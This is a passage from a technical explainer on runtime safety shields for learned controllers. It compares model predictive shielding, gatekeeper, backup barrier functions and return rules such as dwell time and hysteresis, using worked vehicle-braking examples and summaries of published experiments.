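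The experiment also went beyond what the theorem covers. The team derived the switching rule from a simplified MATLAB model, then ran it on the more detailed RTDS model, which includes noise in the transmission lines. λ covers the terms missing from the Taylor series but not differences between the model and the grid. Under the backup program, the voltages in the two models differed by at most 0.38 volts with solar panels alone, well below the 2.3-volt margin at which the shield switched, and by at most 1.4 volts with all three sources. The shield's success in simulation therefore owes something to the accuracy of the simplified model as well as to the proof.

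An extended version, *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics*, adds an explicit bound on model error to the proof. According to a talk announcement from Stony Brook University (2023), this meant changing the definitions of the certificate and the switching condition, as well as the method of deriving the certificate. The reason is the same as for the car with uncertain brakes. If the real rate of change of s can differ from the model's by up to ε, the rate of change of E can differ by up to ε times the steepness of E. The backup program needs that much in reserve at the edge of φ, and the prediction needs a matching margin. The extended paper reports that the shield remained safe under attack with only approximate dynamics, and that on average it still switched just a few control periods before a violation.

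### When the error bound is statistical

All of these tests need a bound that always holds. A model learned from data usually has a bound that only probably holds, so the safety guarantee is probabilistic too.

*Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics* (2025) shows how this can work even when some state variables cannot be measured. The method starts with a prior distribution over possible models and updates it with recorded inputs and outputs. It then samples models that fit the data and searches for one function E that could serve as a certificate. Finally, it checks E on additional models not used in the search. If E passes, it is valid for the true system with high probability, assuming that the system has polynomial dynamics and that the prior was reasonable.

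*Probably Approximate Safety Verification of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (2019) expresses its guarantee with two numbers, an error probability and a confidence. Both are needed because a certificate that fails too often could still pass every random check by chance. Suppose a certificate passes 1,375 independent random checks. If it failed in more than 1 percent of cases, the chance of passing them all would be below 0.99¹³⁷⁵, or about one in a million. The checks therefore support an error probability of at most 1 percent with 99.9999 percent confidence, but they can't lower that bound to zero. If the cases are states, even a rare failure could matter a lot, because the checks sample states at random while the network may repeatedly steer the machine into the same bad region.

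Whether risk grows with running time depends on what the probability refers to. In the Bayesian method, it is the probability that the certificate is valid for this system. A valid certificate holds at every step, so running the machine for longer adds no risk. But a bound on the prediction error of a single step can fail anew at each step. Such a bound can come from the error bar of a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The car makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If the prediction error has an independent one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the bound at each decision, the chance of at least one failure in an hour is about 3.5 percent. Most failures might be harmless, but the proof covers only runs without any.

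### When the disturbance exceeds the bound

If the real disturbance is larger than the bound, the next state may lie outside N and possibly outside φ, so the induction no longer holds. What happens to the machine then depends on how long the disturbance exceeds the bound and how far the machine is from an unsafe state.

The set-valued test accepted the car at 13 meters with a disturbance bound of 0.5 m/s². Suppose the real disturbance is 1 m/s² toward the wall, so the commanded acceleration of +3 m/s² becomes 4 m/s². After one period the car is 11.98 meters from the wall at 10.4 m/s, and E = 108.16 − 107.82 = 0.34, so it has left φ. If the disturbance was a single gust and the brakes then deliver their nominal 5 m/s², the car stops 1.16 meters from the wall. If the disturbance comes from a steep slope that continues to the wall, the car brakes at only 4 m/s² and hits the wall at 3.5 m/s.

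A program with several branches, like the one for the Duffing oscillator, may do worse, because it aborts when the state is outside all of its invariants.

The shield can detect that the measured state is outside the set it predicted, but only after the machine has acted. REVEL also keeps the same worst-case model throughout training, so detecting an error would not correct the next prediction. Anderson and colleagues warn that users who describe the environment badly may feel a false sense of security.

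## Looking further ahead: simulating the backup before accepting an action

Every test so far relies on a large invariant computed and verified before the machine runs. One short formula describes all the recoverable states for the car approaching a wall, but there may be no practical way to find such a formula for a robot with a dozen state variables. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) notes that checking safety from every state can take time exponential in the number of state variables, and that many methods of the time could handle only a few. Unfamiliar surroundings add still more variables, because a proof that covers any arrangement of walls and trees has to treat their positions as part of the state.

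Bastani's alternative, *model predictive shielding*, replaces most of the invariant with computation at run time. The shield predicts the state that the network's action would produce, simulates the backup program from there, and accepts the action only if the simulated recovery succeeds. It needs to check only one state at a time, using the current obstacle positions from the sensors.

A simulation has to end somewhere, and a car that has avoided the wall for two seconds may still hit it in the third. The rule therefore keeps a small verified invariant, the *terminal set* φ₀, and counts a recovery as successful once it gets there. For the car, φ₀ can be the set of parked cars, with v = 0 and d ≥ 0. With a limit of N checks, the test is

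```
s' = state reached from s by the network's action π(s)
repeat N times:
    if s' is in φ₀:    accept π(s) and stop
    if s' is unsafe:   reject π(s) and stop
    s' = state reached from s' by the backup action P(s')
reject π(s)
```

After a rejection, the machine executes P(s) for one control period, and the procedure restarts from the new state. The last line rejects the action if the recovery is still under way after N checks, because an unfinished recovery doesn't show that the backup will succeed. For the same reason, a shield that runs short of computing time can safely stop early and reject the action.

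### Why the induction still works

The proof has the same structure as the one for the one-step test, with recoverable states in place of φ. A state is recoverable if the simulation, started there, would reach φ₀ within its N checks without first entering an unsafe state. Suppose s_t is recoverable.

If the shield accepts the network's action, s_{t+1} is recoverable, because the shield has just simulated a successful recovery from that state.

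If the shield rejects the action, the machine executes P(s_t). Suppose the recovery from s_t reaches φ₀ in j steps. If j is at least 1, s_{t+1} is the next state on that recovery, with j − 1 steps left to reach φ₀. If j is 0, s_t is already in φ₀, and the backup program keeps the system there because φ₀ is invariant.

In both cases s_{t+1} is recoverable, and every recoverable state is safe. Bastani assumes that the system begins in φ₀, but the induction works from any recoverable initial state.

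The shield overrides without first simulating the backup program from s_t, because the previous decision already established that s_t is recoverable. This saves computation, but the guarantee at each step then depends on the last prediction having been right. Bastani assumes an exact, deterministic model.

### A recovery controller without a proof

Simulation also changes what the engineers have to prove about the backup program, which Bastani divides into two parts. Inside φ₀, a simple stabilizing controller holds the system near a safe resting point, and this part needs a proof. Outside φ₀, a *recovery policy* steers the system toward φ₀, and it can be anything, including a second neural network. If its simulated recoveries often fail, the shield rejects more of the main network's actions, which reduces performance but keeps the system safe.

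A car's recovery policy can brake. It is harder to hand-code a way for a running robot to stop without falling, so Bastani trains the robot's recovery policy by reinforcement learning. Training starts from states that the main network visits and rewards the policy for reaching φ₀.

Bastani tested the method on a cart that had to move right while keeping a pole within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of upright. Both the main network and the recovery policy were neural networks with one hidden layer of 200 units. The terminal set consisted of states near upright from which a standard linear controller could hold the pole, and the simulation ran up to N = 100 steps ahead. Bastani compared this shield with one that had the same terminal set but no recovery policy.

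In runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the network was safe without any shield. The full shield reduced the distance the cart traveled, and the shield without a recovery policy reduced it much further, because the cart could never leave φ₀. When Bastani extended the runs to 1,000 steps, almost none of the states the unshielded network visited were safe, while both shields kept every state safe. Since the small invariant φ₀ was enough for safety on its own, the experiment suggests that the recovery policy's benefit is better performance. Bastani verified φ₀ with a polynomial approximation of the cart's physics, and acknowledges that the formal guarantee does not cover such approximations.

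### How long the horizon has to be

Suppose that the car is moving at 10 m/s and the network proposes to accelerate at 3 m/s². After one period the speed is 10.3 m/s. Each braking period takes off 0.5 m/s, so the car is still moving at 0.3 m/s after 20 periods and stops during the 21st. A shield that simulates 21 periods of braking accepts the action if the wall is at least 11.624 meters away, exactly the threshold of the one-step test with the large invariant. (In Bastani's algorithm, N has to be 22, because the first of the N checks comes before any braking.)

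A shield that simulates only 10 periods of braking rejects the same action at any distance from the wall, because the simulated car is still moving at 5.3 m/s after those periods and so has not reached φ₀. Ten periods of braking can remove at most 5 m/s, so the shield rejects any action that would leave the car moving faster than that. A car that starts from rest therefore never exceeds 5 m/s, even on an empty road.

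Park, Sung and Ahn (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, state the corresponding rule for any backup that brakes: the horizon must exceed the stopping time under maximum braking. In one of their experiments, vehicles drive at up to 10 m/s and can brake at only 1.5 m/s², so they need about 6.7 seconds to stop, and the shield simulates 67 steps. The stopping time doesn't depend on the control period, so halving the period doubles the number of steps needed.

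A larger terminal set shortens the horizon. Suppose φ₀ contains every state in which the car moves at 5 m/s or less and can stop in time. This set is also invariant under braking, and the car at 10.3 m/s slows to 5 m/s or less after 11 periods instead of 21. If φ₀ grows to the full invariant v² ≤ 10d, the first check decides every case that matters, so N = 1 is enough. The one-step test is thus the special case of model predictive shielding in which the full invariant is computed in advance.

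If the horizon is long enough, simulation can accept more actions than a check against a precomputed invariant. For the car, both methods accept the same actions because v² ≤ 10d contains every recoverable state. Most computed invariants leave out some recoverable states, and simulation may show that the backup program recovers from them. A longer horizon never removes a state from the recoverable set, but once the horizon covers the longest recovery, further steps only add computing time.

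### Switching later than the next step

Model predictive shielding checks whether the backup program could take over after one period. *Gatekeeper* (Agrawal, Chen and Panagou, 2023) checks whether it could take over at some later moment. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes both rules in the same notation, which makes the difference easy to see.

A *candidate run* of length m is a simulation in which the network controls the system for m periods and the backup program then takes over. The run is valid if it stays safe throughout and ends in φ₀. Model predictive shielding checks only the run with m = 1. Gatekeeper searches all m up to a limit M and picks the largest m whose run is valid. If that m is at least 1, the network stays in control; otherwise the backup program acts.

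The search makes no difference for the car and the wall. Full braking is the shortest way to stop, so if the car could still stop after five more periods under the network, it could also stop after one. This assumes that the horizon is long enough and that the network can't brake harder than the backup program. The two rules give different results when the backup is available now, unavailable for a while, and available again later.

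Suppose the wall is replaced with a railway crossing that occupies the stretch from 10.5 to 14.5 meters ahead. The car may drive over the crossing but must not stop on it, so φ₀ now contains the states in which the car is parked anywhere else. The car is moving at 10 m/s, and the network's output would hold that speed.

| Periods under the network before braking | Stopping point (m) | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
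| 0 | 10 | yes, before the crossing |
| 1 | 11 | no |
| 2 | 12 | no |
| 3 | 13 | no |
| 4 | 14 | no |
| 5 | 15 | yes, past the crossing |

Model predictive shielding checks the run with m = 1, which ends with the car stopped on the rails, so it brakes. Gatekeeper finds the safe run with m = 5 and lets the car drive on. The two also differ when the car is standing at the edge of the crossing. A single period of acceleration at 3 m/s² followed by braking would move it 2.4 centimeters, onto the rails, so model predictive shielding never lets it start. Gatekeeper lets it start because 1.3 seconds of acceleration followed by braking would carry it 4.06 meters, just past the far edge.

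Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts the network's action in every state where model predictive shielding does. If model predictive shielding accepts the action, the candidate run with m = 1 is valid. Gatekeeper's search includes m = 1, so the largest valid m is at least 1 and gatekeeper accepts the action too. The crossing shows that gatekeeper also accepts some actions that model predictive shielding rejects.

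The theorem compares single decisions made in the same state with the same backup program and terminal set. It doesn't guarantee that gatekeeper overrides less often over a whole trip, because after their first disagreement the two shields take the machine to different states. Kim and colleagues also warn that gatekeeper behaves almost exactly like model predictive shielding if M is small or the search tries too few values of m.

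### Why yesterday's plan is still good, and when it isn't

After accepting a run with m = 5, gatekeeper can let the car enter a state where braking immediately would be unsafe. One period later, the car is a meter closer to the crossing, and braking would stop it on the rails. The car stays safe by following the rest of the run that the shield has already checked, which is four more periods under the network and then braking.

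This remainder is still valid if the model is exact. The real state after one period is then the second state of the simulated run, and the later states are also unchanged. Since the whole run was safe and ended in φ₀, its remainder is also safe and ends in φ₀. Gatekeeper can therefore skip the search for a while and count down from five to four to three. If it searches again, it will find at least the remainder of the old run.

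Once the countdown reaches zero and the backup program is in control, the remainder gets shorter with every period and eventually has to be extended. Park and colleagues prove the general form of this step. Their shield stores a safe sequence of actions that ends in an invariant set. When it overrides the controller, it executes the first action, moves the others forward by one place, and appends an action that keeps the system in the invariant set. For a parked car, the appended action is to stay parked. By induction, the shield always has a complete safe sequence stored.

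The argument fails if the car's state or anything else turns out differently than in the simulation. Suppose that, just after the car's first period at constant speed, a vehicle ahead stops with its rear bumper at 14.8 meters. The stored plan, which stops the car at 15 meters, now ends in a collision. Braking immediately would stop the car at 11 meters, on the rails. If gatekeeper searches again and finds no valid run, it hands control to the backup program, which can't keep the car safe here.

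Model predictive shielding would have stopped the car half a meter before the crossing. It accepts only actions after which the backup program can take over immediately, so a wrong forecast about the following seconds does less harm. It could still fail if the forecast is wrong for the two seconds that braking takes. Gatekeeper also relies on the forecast for the time the network is in control, and it has no other plan during that time. If the forecast changes while the shield is still counting down, it won't react until its next search.

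Gatekeeper must also forecast the network's actions accurately, because its candidate run contains several future ones. The one-step rules use only the action the network has already proposed. If the network computes its action from the state alone, the shield can run a copy of it in the simulation and get the same actions. A network that works from camera images would be harder to forecast, because the simulation would also have to produce the images. Kim and colleagues treat the network-side controller as a function of the state and mention the accuracy of the predictive model only briefly, as a limitation of all the methods they compare.

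### Limiting how fast the safety margin shrinks

The third method in the comparison, the *backup control barrier function*, also simulates the backup program but rarely executes the backup's action. It measures how close the simulated recovery comes to failure and limits how quickly that margin may shrink.

Let E_P(s) be the worst value that a safety function takes along the simulated recovery from s, including its value for the terminal set at the end. (Kim and colleagues use the opposite sign.) E_P is zero or negative exactly when the recovery succeeds. For the car, it is the negative of the spare distance, so at 11.5 meters and 10 m/s it is −1.5. The filter requires

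dE_P/dt ≤ α(−E_P)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The system can use up its margin quickly while the margin is large and must slow down as it gets close to zero. In practice the filter applies a constraint of this form at a finite number of points along the simulated recovery. Among the actions that satisfy all of them, it executes the one closest to the network's proposal.

If the car accelerates at a, its spare distance shrinks at the rate v(1 + a/5). For the proposed +3 m/s² at 10 m/s, this is 16 meters per second. With α(x) = 5x and a spare distance of 1.5 meters, the limit is 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 meters per second, and the largest acceleration within that limit is −1.25 m/s². The car therefore brakes gently, while each of the switching rules would brake at the full 5 m/s². But this filter intervenes much earlier. At 10 m/s it allows +3 m/s² only if the spare distance is at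 least 3.2 meters, about twice what the one-step test requires.

Kim and colleagues relate this method to gatekeeper with a second theorem. If the barrier filter leaves the network's action unchanged in s and in every recoverable state close to s, the network can run for some short time without leaving the recoverable states. A positive switching time therefore exists, and gatekeeper accepts as well. The theorem does not cover states on the edge of the region where the barrier filter is inactive. It also treats the switching time as continuous, whereas an actual search tries whole control periods and could miss a valid switching time shorter than one period.

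### A hallway and a highway

Kim and colleagues compared the three methods in simulation. In one task, a robot had to travel along a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly passed through. The obstacle moved at 3 m/s and the robot at no more than 1.5 m/s, so the robot couldn't outrun it. The backup program drove the robot into the only shelter, a pocket in the side wall, and kept it there.

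In the other task, a car drove along a five-lane highway at 10 m/s. Its own lane was clear, the adjacent lane had a moving vehicle in it, and the backup program steered the car into an empty lane farther over.

| | Gatekeeper | Model predictive shielding | Backup barrier function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway: steps with the original action kept | 87.5% | 55.3% | 28.8% |
| Hallway: reached the goal | yes | no | no |
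| Hallway: average computing time | 10.9 ms | 1.3 ms | 10.3 ms |
| Highway: steps with the original action kept | 100% | 67.5% | 60.8% |
| Highway: reached the goal | yes | yes | yes |
| Highway: average computing time | 3.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 27.9 ms |

The hallway poses the same problem as the railway crossing. With model predictive shielding or the barrier filter, the robot went back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached and never reached the goal. Under gatekeeper, it waited in the pocket while the obstacle passed once, and left when the search found a later moment at which it could still switch safely. On the highway, the car could have stayed in its lane, so keeping 100 percent of the original actions was correct. The other two methods made the car change lanes unnecessarily because they judged its path by whether the backup maneuver would soon be possible.

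In the hallway, Gatekeeper's search took about eight times as long as the single check. Kim and colleagues wrote a version that simulates all the candidate runs in parallel, and it made the same decisions in 1.3 milliseconds on average.

These numbers are averages over only five trials per task, with random starting conditions. The protected controllers weren't neural networks. The hallway robot used a conventional feedback controller that steered along the center line, and the highway car used an optimizer that followed its lane. Both are smooth and easy to forecast, which suits a method that has to predict the controller's actions several seconds ahead. In the hallway, a candidate run could last 22 seconds, with 10 under the original controller and 12 under the backup program. Panagou, who helped develop gatekeeper, is also a co-author of the comparison. The inclusion theorem doesn't depend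 on any of this, but the size of the advantage might change with a neural policy, an imperfect forecast or a backup program better suited to the task.

### Recoveries under random disturbances

If the dynamics are random, the same recovery can end differently from one run to the next. In *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, Li and Bastani (2019) therefore simulate it many times with random disturbances. Their backup program plans a path to a resting point and then corrects its course at every step. For each step of the recovery, the shield fits a box around the simulated deviations from the planned path. It accepts the network's action if the path, widened by these boxes, stays safe and ends inside the terminal set.

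How much the boxes prove depends on the number of simulations. If a state has n variables and the number of simulations K satisfies

K ≥ (n log(2eK/n) + log(4/δ)) / ε²

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the box for a given step contains at least a fraction 1 − ε of all possible deviations. Over a recovery of T steps, the error probabilities add up to (T + 1)ε and (T + 1)δ. The resulting theorem covers a single decision: if the current state is recoverable with high probability, the next one very probably is too. It doesn't promise safety over an unlimited run, and Li and Bastani explain that no such promise is possible here, since an extremely large disturbance could occur at any step.

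The formula requires many simulations. The experiments used 1,500, which gives an ε of about 0.16 per step with four state variables and δ = 0.01. After seven steps, the combined error bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative. To save time, Li and Bastani also computed the boxes once, from a fixed starting state, and reused them everywhere. They estimated the terminal set from samples instead of verifying it. They acknowledge that these shortcuts break the guarantee.

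Even so, the shield kept the system safe in every test, over 50 scenarios with three random seeds each. The tests covered a cart with a pole and two kinds of particle moving among obstacles. The network alone was often unsafe, and the original form of model predictive shielding, which ignores disturbances, was only slightly better. In the hardest task, the robust shield lowered the probability of reaching the goal by about 20 percent. The results show that allowing for disturbances matters in practice, but they are experimental and don't follow from the theorem.

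### Planning a better recovery

A backup program that can only stop the robot can keep it safe but leave it stuck in front of the same obstacle. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) keeps the acceptance test but changes what happens after an action is rejected. A planner searches for a sequence of n actions that makes progress on the task and passes only through states from which the backup program could recover. The robot executes the first action of the best sequence. If the planner finds no such sequence, the backup program acts as usual.

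The safety proof needs only one new case, for the first planned action. The planner checks that this action leads to a recoverable state before proposing it, so the induction continues as before.

To compare plans, the planner adds up the rewards over the n steps, multiplying each by a power of a discount factor γ < 1 so that later rewards count for less. For rewards after the n steps, it uses the network's own estimate. Banerjee and colleagues measure the reward lost to overrides as the *recovery regret*, the expected gap between the best return possible from a state and the best return after the recovery action. They prove that, as the planner's search effort grows without limit, this regret is at most of order γⁿ. With γ = 0.9, seven more steps of planning would roughly halve the bound. The computation needed for an exhaustive search grows exponentially with n, and the experiments used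 n = 5.

The network trains with the planner in the loop and learns from its recoveries, so it needs fewer overrides. After training, the new shield intervened 76 percent less often than ordinary model predictive shielding. In the hardest navigation task, a robot that could accelerate in any direction had to pass through openings in two rotating walls around its goal. Ordinary shielding overrode the network about 240 times per episode and ended with an average return of −0.9, and most of its training runs ended with a robot that couldn't get past the first wall. With planned recoveries, the shield made about 24 overrides per episode and the average return was 13.0. Part of this gain comes from the better network rather than the better recovery action, because each shield guarded a network that had trained with it. Banerjee and colleagues, like Bastani, assume a perfect deterministic model.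 Each planned override also took an average of 0.4 seconds in unoptimized code, which is four control periods of the example car.

### Simulating with a learned model

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, drop the assumption that engineers know the dynamics. The shield learns them from the machine's own experience with Gaussian processes. It then predicts one step under the network and the following steps under the backup program. Each prediction is a bell-shaped distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and the shield turns it into an ellipsoid of likely states:

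(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) ≤ z²

A larger z gives a larger ellipsoid and a smaller risk ε_t at step t. The shield accepts the network's action if every ellipsoid lies in the safe region and the last one also lies in the terminal set. Because the backup program is linear, the shield can compute the ellipsoids directly from formulas, without random simulations.

The shield guarantees that the system stays safe for T steps with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the sum of the per-step risks ε_t. If the risk is one in 10,000 per step, for example, the bound after 1,000 steps is 90 percent. This guarantee holds only if the learned model's error bars are accurate and the true distributions are close to bell-shaped. The designer also has to supply a backup program and a verified terminal set at the start, which is a lot to require when the system's dynamics are supposed to be unknown.

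At the end of training, the shielded system was safe in every run on ten simulated tasks. Some violations occurred earlier, before the model had enough data for its error bars to be reliable. This is a limitation for a method that learns on the machine it protects, because the guarantee is missing when the network is least trained.

Goodall and Belardinelli treat the horizon as a trade-off between computing time and conservatism. A short horizon leaves the backup program little time to reach the terminal set, so the shield overrides more often. Beyond a certain length, extra steps make no noticeable difference. But a long horizon can't make up for a weak backup program. In Hopper, one of the ten tasks, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables earns one reward for staying upright and another for moving forward. With a horizon of 100 steps, the shield overrode the network at every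 step. The robot never fell and collected the full 1,000 points for staying upright, but it earned nothing for moving forward. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the linear backup controller and its small terminal set.

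## Handing control back, and rapid switching

After an override, something has to determine when the network may act again. Algorithm 3 and model predictive shielding need no extra machinery for this. They test every new proposal, and the network is back in control as soon as one passes. Other designs make the network wait longer. There are four main return rules:

- *Decide afresh at every step.* The shield runs the acceptance test and keeps no memory of earlier overrides.
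- *Keep the backup program in control for good.* The network stays out until a person re-enables it.
- *Return after a fixed time.* The backup program acts for at least a set period, the *dwell time*, before the shield considers the network again.
- *Return on a stricter condition.* The state has to satisfy a more demanding condition than the acceptance test. This is *hysteresis*, the principle that stops a thermostat from clicking on and off around a single temperature. It might turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21.

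According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the original Simplex architecture kept the backup program in control permanently once it took over. That suits a factory, where engineers would want to find the bug before trying the new software again, but it works less well for a neural policy. The shield for the 30-degree pendulum overrode about one decision in 12,000, and under this rule a single override would have removed the network from control for the rest of the run.

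### How the car starts to chatter

With the invariant v² ≤ 10d, control hardly ever switches back and forth between the network and the shield, because braking restores none of the car's spare distance. Once the network has used up that distance, the car brakes almost all the way to the wall. A small change to the invariant is enough to cause chattering.

Suppose an engineer doesn't quite trust the brakes and assumes only 4 m/s² in the proof. The backup program still brakes at 5 m/s², and the brakes deliver it. The invariant is now E(s) = v² − 8d ≤ 0 and the spare distance is d − v²/8. A step that covers a distance ℓ at acceleration a uses up

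ℓ(1 + a/4)

Accelerating at 3 m/s² reduces the car's spare distance by 1.75 times the distance traveled, while full braking increases it by 0.25 times the distance traveled. Near 10 m/s, one accelerating step uses about 1.78 meters of spare distance and one braking step restores about 0.24 meters, a ratio of roughly seven to one.

Now suppose the car is 14.3 meters from the wall at 10 m/s, and the network proposes +3 m/s² at every step. The car has 1.8 meters to spare, so the shield accepts the first proposal. That leaves 2 centimeters to spare, and the shield rejects the next six proposals. At 7.3 m/s it accepts one, rejects six more, accepts one, and then rejects five. Each burst of braking lasts at most six steps, rather than seven, because the car uses less of its spare distance to accelerate for a tenth of a second as it slows down.

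The invariant holds throughout. Each accepted action leads to a state the shield has checked, and each braking step lowers E because the real brakes are stronger than the proof assumed. The car can go on like this all the way to the wall without hitting it.

Measurement noise can have a similar effect. If the true state is close to the boundary of the acceptance test, small errors can change the decision from one step to the next. *The Space-Time Transform* (Malik, 2026) analyzes the effect of noise on control barrier function filters, which adjust the network's action continuously instead of switching. These filters compute the action from the current measurements and their rates of change, with no memory, so fast noise passes straight into the control signal. If the action affects the safety function only through a higher derivative, the noise grows further before it reaches the control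 signal.

Smoothing the readings first can reduce rapid switching, but Malik proves that it can also let the system cross the safety boundary. A smoothed value contains old data, so it still looks safe when the system reaches the boundary. If the car averages its last five distance readings, the result is 0.2 seconds old on average, so at a steady 10 m/s the wall appears two meters farther away than it is. Malik instead builds the smoothing into the safety constraint and bounds the error that the lag can cause. In simulations of a third-order system, this method was safe in every run and cut the total variation of the control signal, the sum of all its changes, by over 99 percent compared with conventional barrier methods. A switching shield would need its own version of that proof. A simpler defense is to make the gap between the acceptance and return conditions wider than the noise.

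### What rapid switching costs

Passengers are the first to notice rapid switching. When the shield accepts the neural controller's action for a single step, the car's acceleration jumps from −5 to +3 m/s² and back a tenth of a second later. Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, give the example of a pacemaker whose two controllers call for 65 and 120 heartbeats per minute. A sudden jump between these rates can make the patient dizzy, even if both are safe. Switching also wears out hardware. In the car example, the brakes release and clamp again about every 0.7 seconds.

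Jäger and colleagues point out that fast switching can also make a system unstable, even when each controller is stable on its own. A stable controller may let an error grow briefly before it shrinks. If the controllers alternate quickly enough, the shield can replace each one just as the error would have started to shrink, and the phases of growth add up. The invariant still keeps the state inside φ, but the system may keep oscillating there.

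Progress is harder to reason about. If the network, the backup program and the machine are all deterministic, and the shield decides afresh at each step, then a system that returns to exactly the same state will repeat the same cycle forever. The robot that kept retreating into its hallway pocket was close to this situation, although a moving obstacle drove its cycle.

A system can still make progress when it switches between controllers in cycles. In *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers*, Sprague and Ögren (2023) study behavior trees, which robot programmers use to choose among controllers based on whether each is running, has succeeded or has failed. They present what they call the first general theorem that such a system reaches its goal even if control passes around in cycles. They say the result also covers earlier work that combined black-box learned controllers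 with model-based ones. Such a proof requires knowing where each controller takes the system. The acceptance test doesn't provide this information because it checks only that the next state is recoverable.

### Repeated overrides in the 2019 benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues' shield makes a new decision at every step about whether to override the neural controller. In some of their benchmarks, one unsafe run was associated with dozens or hundreds of overrides. Each row below covers 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps.

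| Benchmark | State variables | Failures without the shield | Overrides | Overrides per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 185 | 1 |
| 4-car platoon | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 8-car platoon | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 27 |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 38 |
| Oscillator | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 253 |

A platoon is a line of cars that have to keep a safe distance from one another. With four cars, one correction per failure was apparently enough. With eight, Zhu and colleagues found that the network often proposed another unsafe action right after the backup program had corrected the previous one. The shield then had to override the network several times before the system reached a region the network could handle. They report that every state in which the shield intervened really was unsafe, so they attribute the repeated overrides to the network rather than to an overcautious program.

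The oscillator in the table combines a two-dimensional switched oscillator with a filter that adds 16 variables, and its output must stay below a threshold. Without the shield, the network often drove the system back and forth across the boundary between safe and unsafe. Zhu and colleagues judged that 74 percent of the overrides prevented an unsafe decision. They attribute the other overrides, about 24,000, to the search for the backup program, which penalized unsafe states so heavily that the program prioritized safety over imitating the network.

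The shield overrode the oscillator's network often, in almost 2 percent of decisions, but the shielded system still settled faster than it did under the program alone, averaging 693.5 steps against 1,135.3.

The override totals are weak evidence about chattering because the paper doesn't count switches. Twenty-seven overrides in a row involve only two switches, one to the backup program and one back, while 27 isolated overrides involve 54. The exact totals may also be unreliable. The main results list 1,080 overrides for the 8-car platoon with an invariant of degree 4, but a separate experiment on the invariant's degree lists 37,990 for the same platoon and degree.

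### Waiting for a fixed time

A dwell time prevents rapid switching directly. In Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot, the network acts only if the acceptance test passes and at least T_d seconds have gone by since the backup program took over. The dwell time can therefore add overrides, but it can't let an unchecked action through.

To choose the dwell time T_d, the team simulated the backup program from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each. They counted the robot as recovered once it had stayed within 10 centimeters of the path for 1.5 seconds. The slowest recovery from any state in which the shield might hand over control took 12.45 seconds, so they set T_d to that value.

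The shield slowed the robot on a square track with sharp corners. The trained network alone averaged 0.730 m/s, the backup program alone 0.490 m/s, and the two together 0.492 m/s. In 12.45 seconds at that speed, the robot covers about 6 meters, and the straight stretches were only 7.5 or 10 meters long, so one override at a corner could leave the backup program in control for most of the next stretch. Some loss of speed was unavoidable because the network alone strayed up to 1.375 meters from the path, and the limit was 1 meter. On a gently curved track, the shield barely changed the speed.

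A fixed dwell time ignores how the recovery is going. The example car brakes at 5 m/s², so a two-second dwell time would bring it from 10 m/s to a stop after every override, even if the network had made only one slightly bad proposal. Jäger and colleagues suggest an *average* dwell time, which allows some quick switches as long as the average interval between switches is long enough. They add that this would require stricter monitoring.

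### Waiting for a margin of m steps

Damare and colleagues use hysteresis. Their condition for returning control to the network is meant to hold when the network could probably act for at least m control periods (m > 1) before the shield had to override it again.

The derivation starts from the current value of E and its rate of change Ė. If the rate stayed constant, then after m periods the value would be

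E(s) + mΔt Ė(s)

The rate could change sign once the network takes over, so the condition assumes that E rises at the speed at which it is now changing in either direction. The result is still zero or negative if

−E(s) ≥ mΔt |Ė(s)|

A second condition keeps the state variables within their operating limits. It shrinks the box of limits as the acceptance test does, but the margins are m times as wide and allow for any action. (The paper's prose calls the combination a disjunction, but its formula joins the conditions with "and", and the reasoning needs both.)

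The result is a heuristic, because Ė can change as soon as the network acts. Damare and colleagues mention a stricter version that uses the largest rate anywhere in the operating region to guarantee m periods without an override. They warn that it might keep the backup program in control for longer than desired.

In the car example, with the original invariant v² ≤ 10d, operating speeds of up to 15 m/s, accelerations of up to 3 m/s², and m = 5, E can rise by at most 16 × 15 = 240 per second. The shield therefore gives control back only when −E ≥ 120, which means the car has 12 meters of spare distance. Braking never adds spare distance under this invariant, so a car that starts with 1.5 meters to spare would stop 1.5 meters from the wall, and the shield would never give control back.

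### A missing test on the step of return

Damare and colleagues write that the return condition can be heuristic because it does not affect safety. This is true of a shield that tests every network action, but their printed decision logic skips one test. The logic has three cases:

```
network in control, and its action fails the test:       switch to the backup program
backup in control, and the return condition holds:       switch to the network
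otherwise:                                               change nothing
```

The logic runs the acceptance test (the negated forward switching condition) only while the network is already in control. On the step when control returns to the network, the middle case applies, and the machine executes the network's action without testing it.

The car can crash as a result. In the earlier run under the original invariant, the car began 11.5 meters from the wall at 10 m/s, and the network kept proposing +3 m/s². After the first override, the car is 10.525 meters from the wall at 9.5 m/s, and E = −15. Because the return condition takes only the state as input and the backup program is in control, Ė is most naturally read as the rate under the backup program. That rate is zero under full braking, so the condition becomes 15 ≥ 0, which is true for every m. With m = 5 and speeds of up to 15 m/s, the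 operating limits also allow this state.

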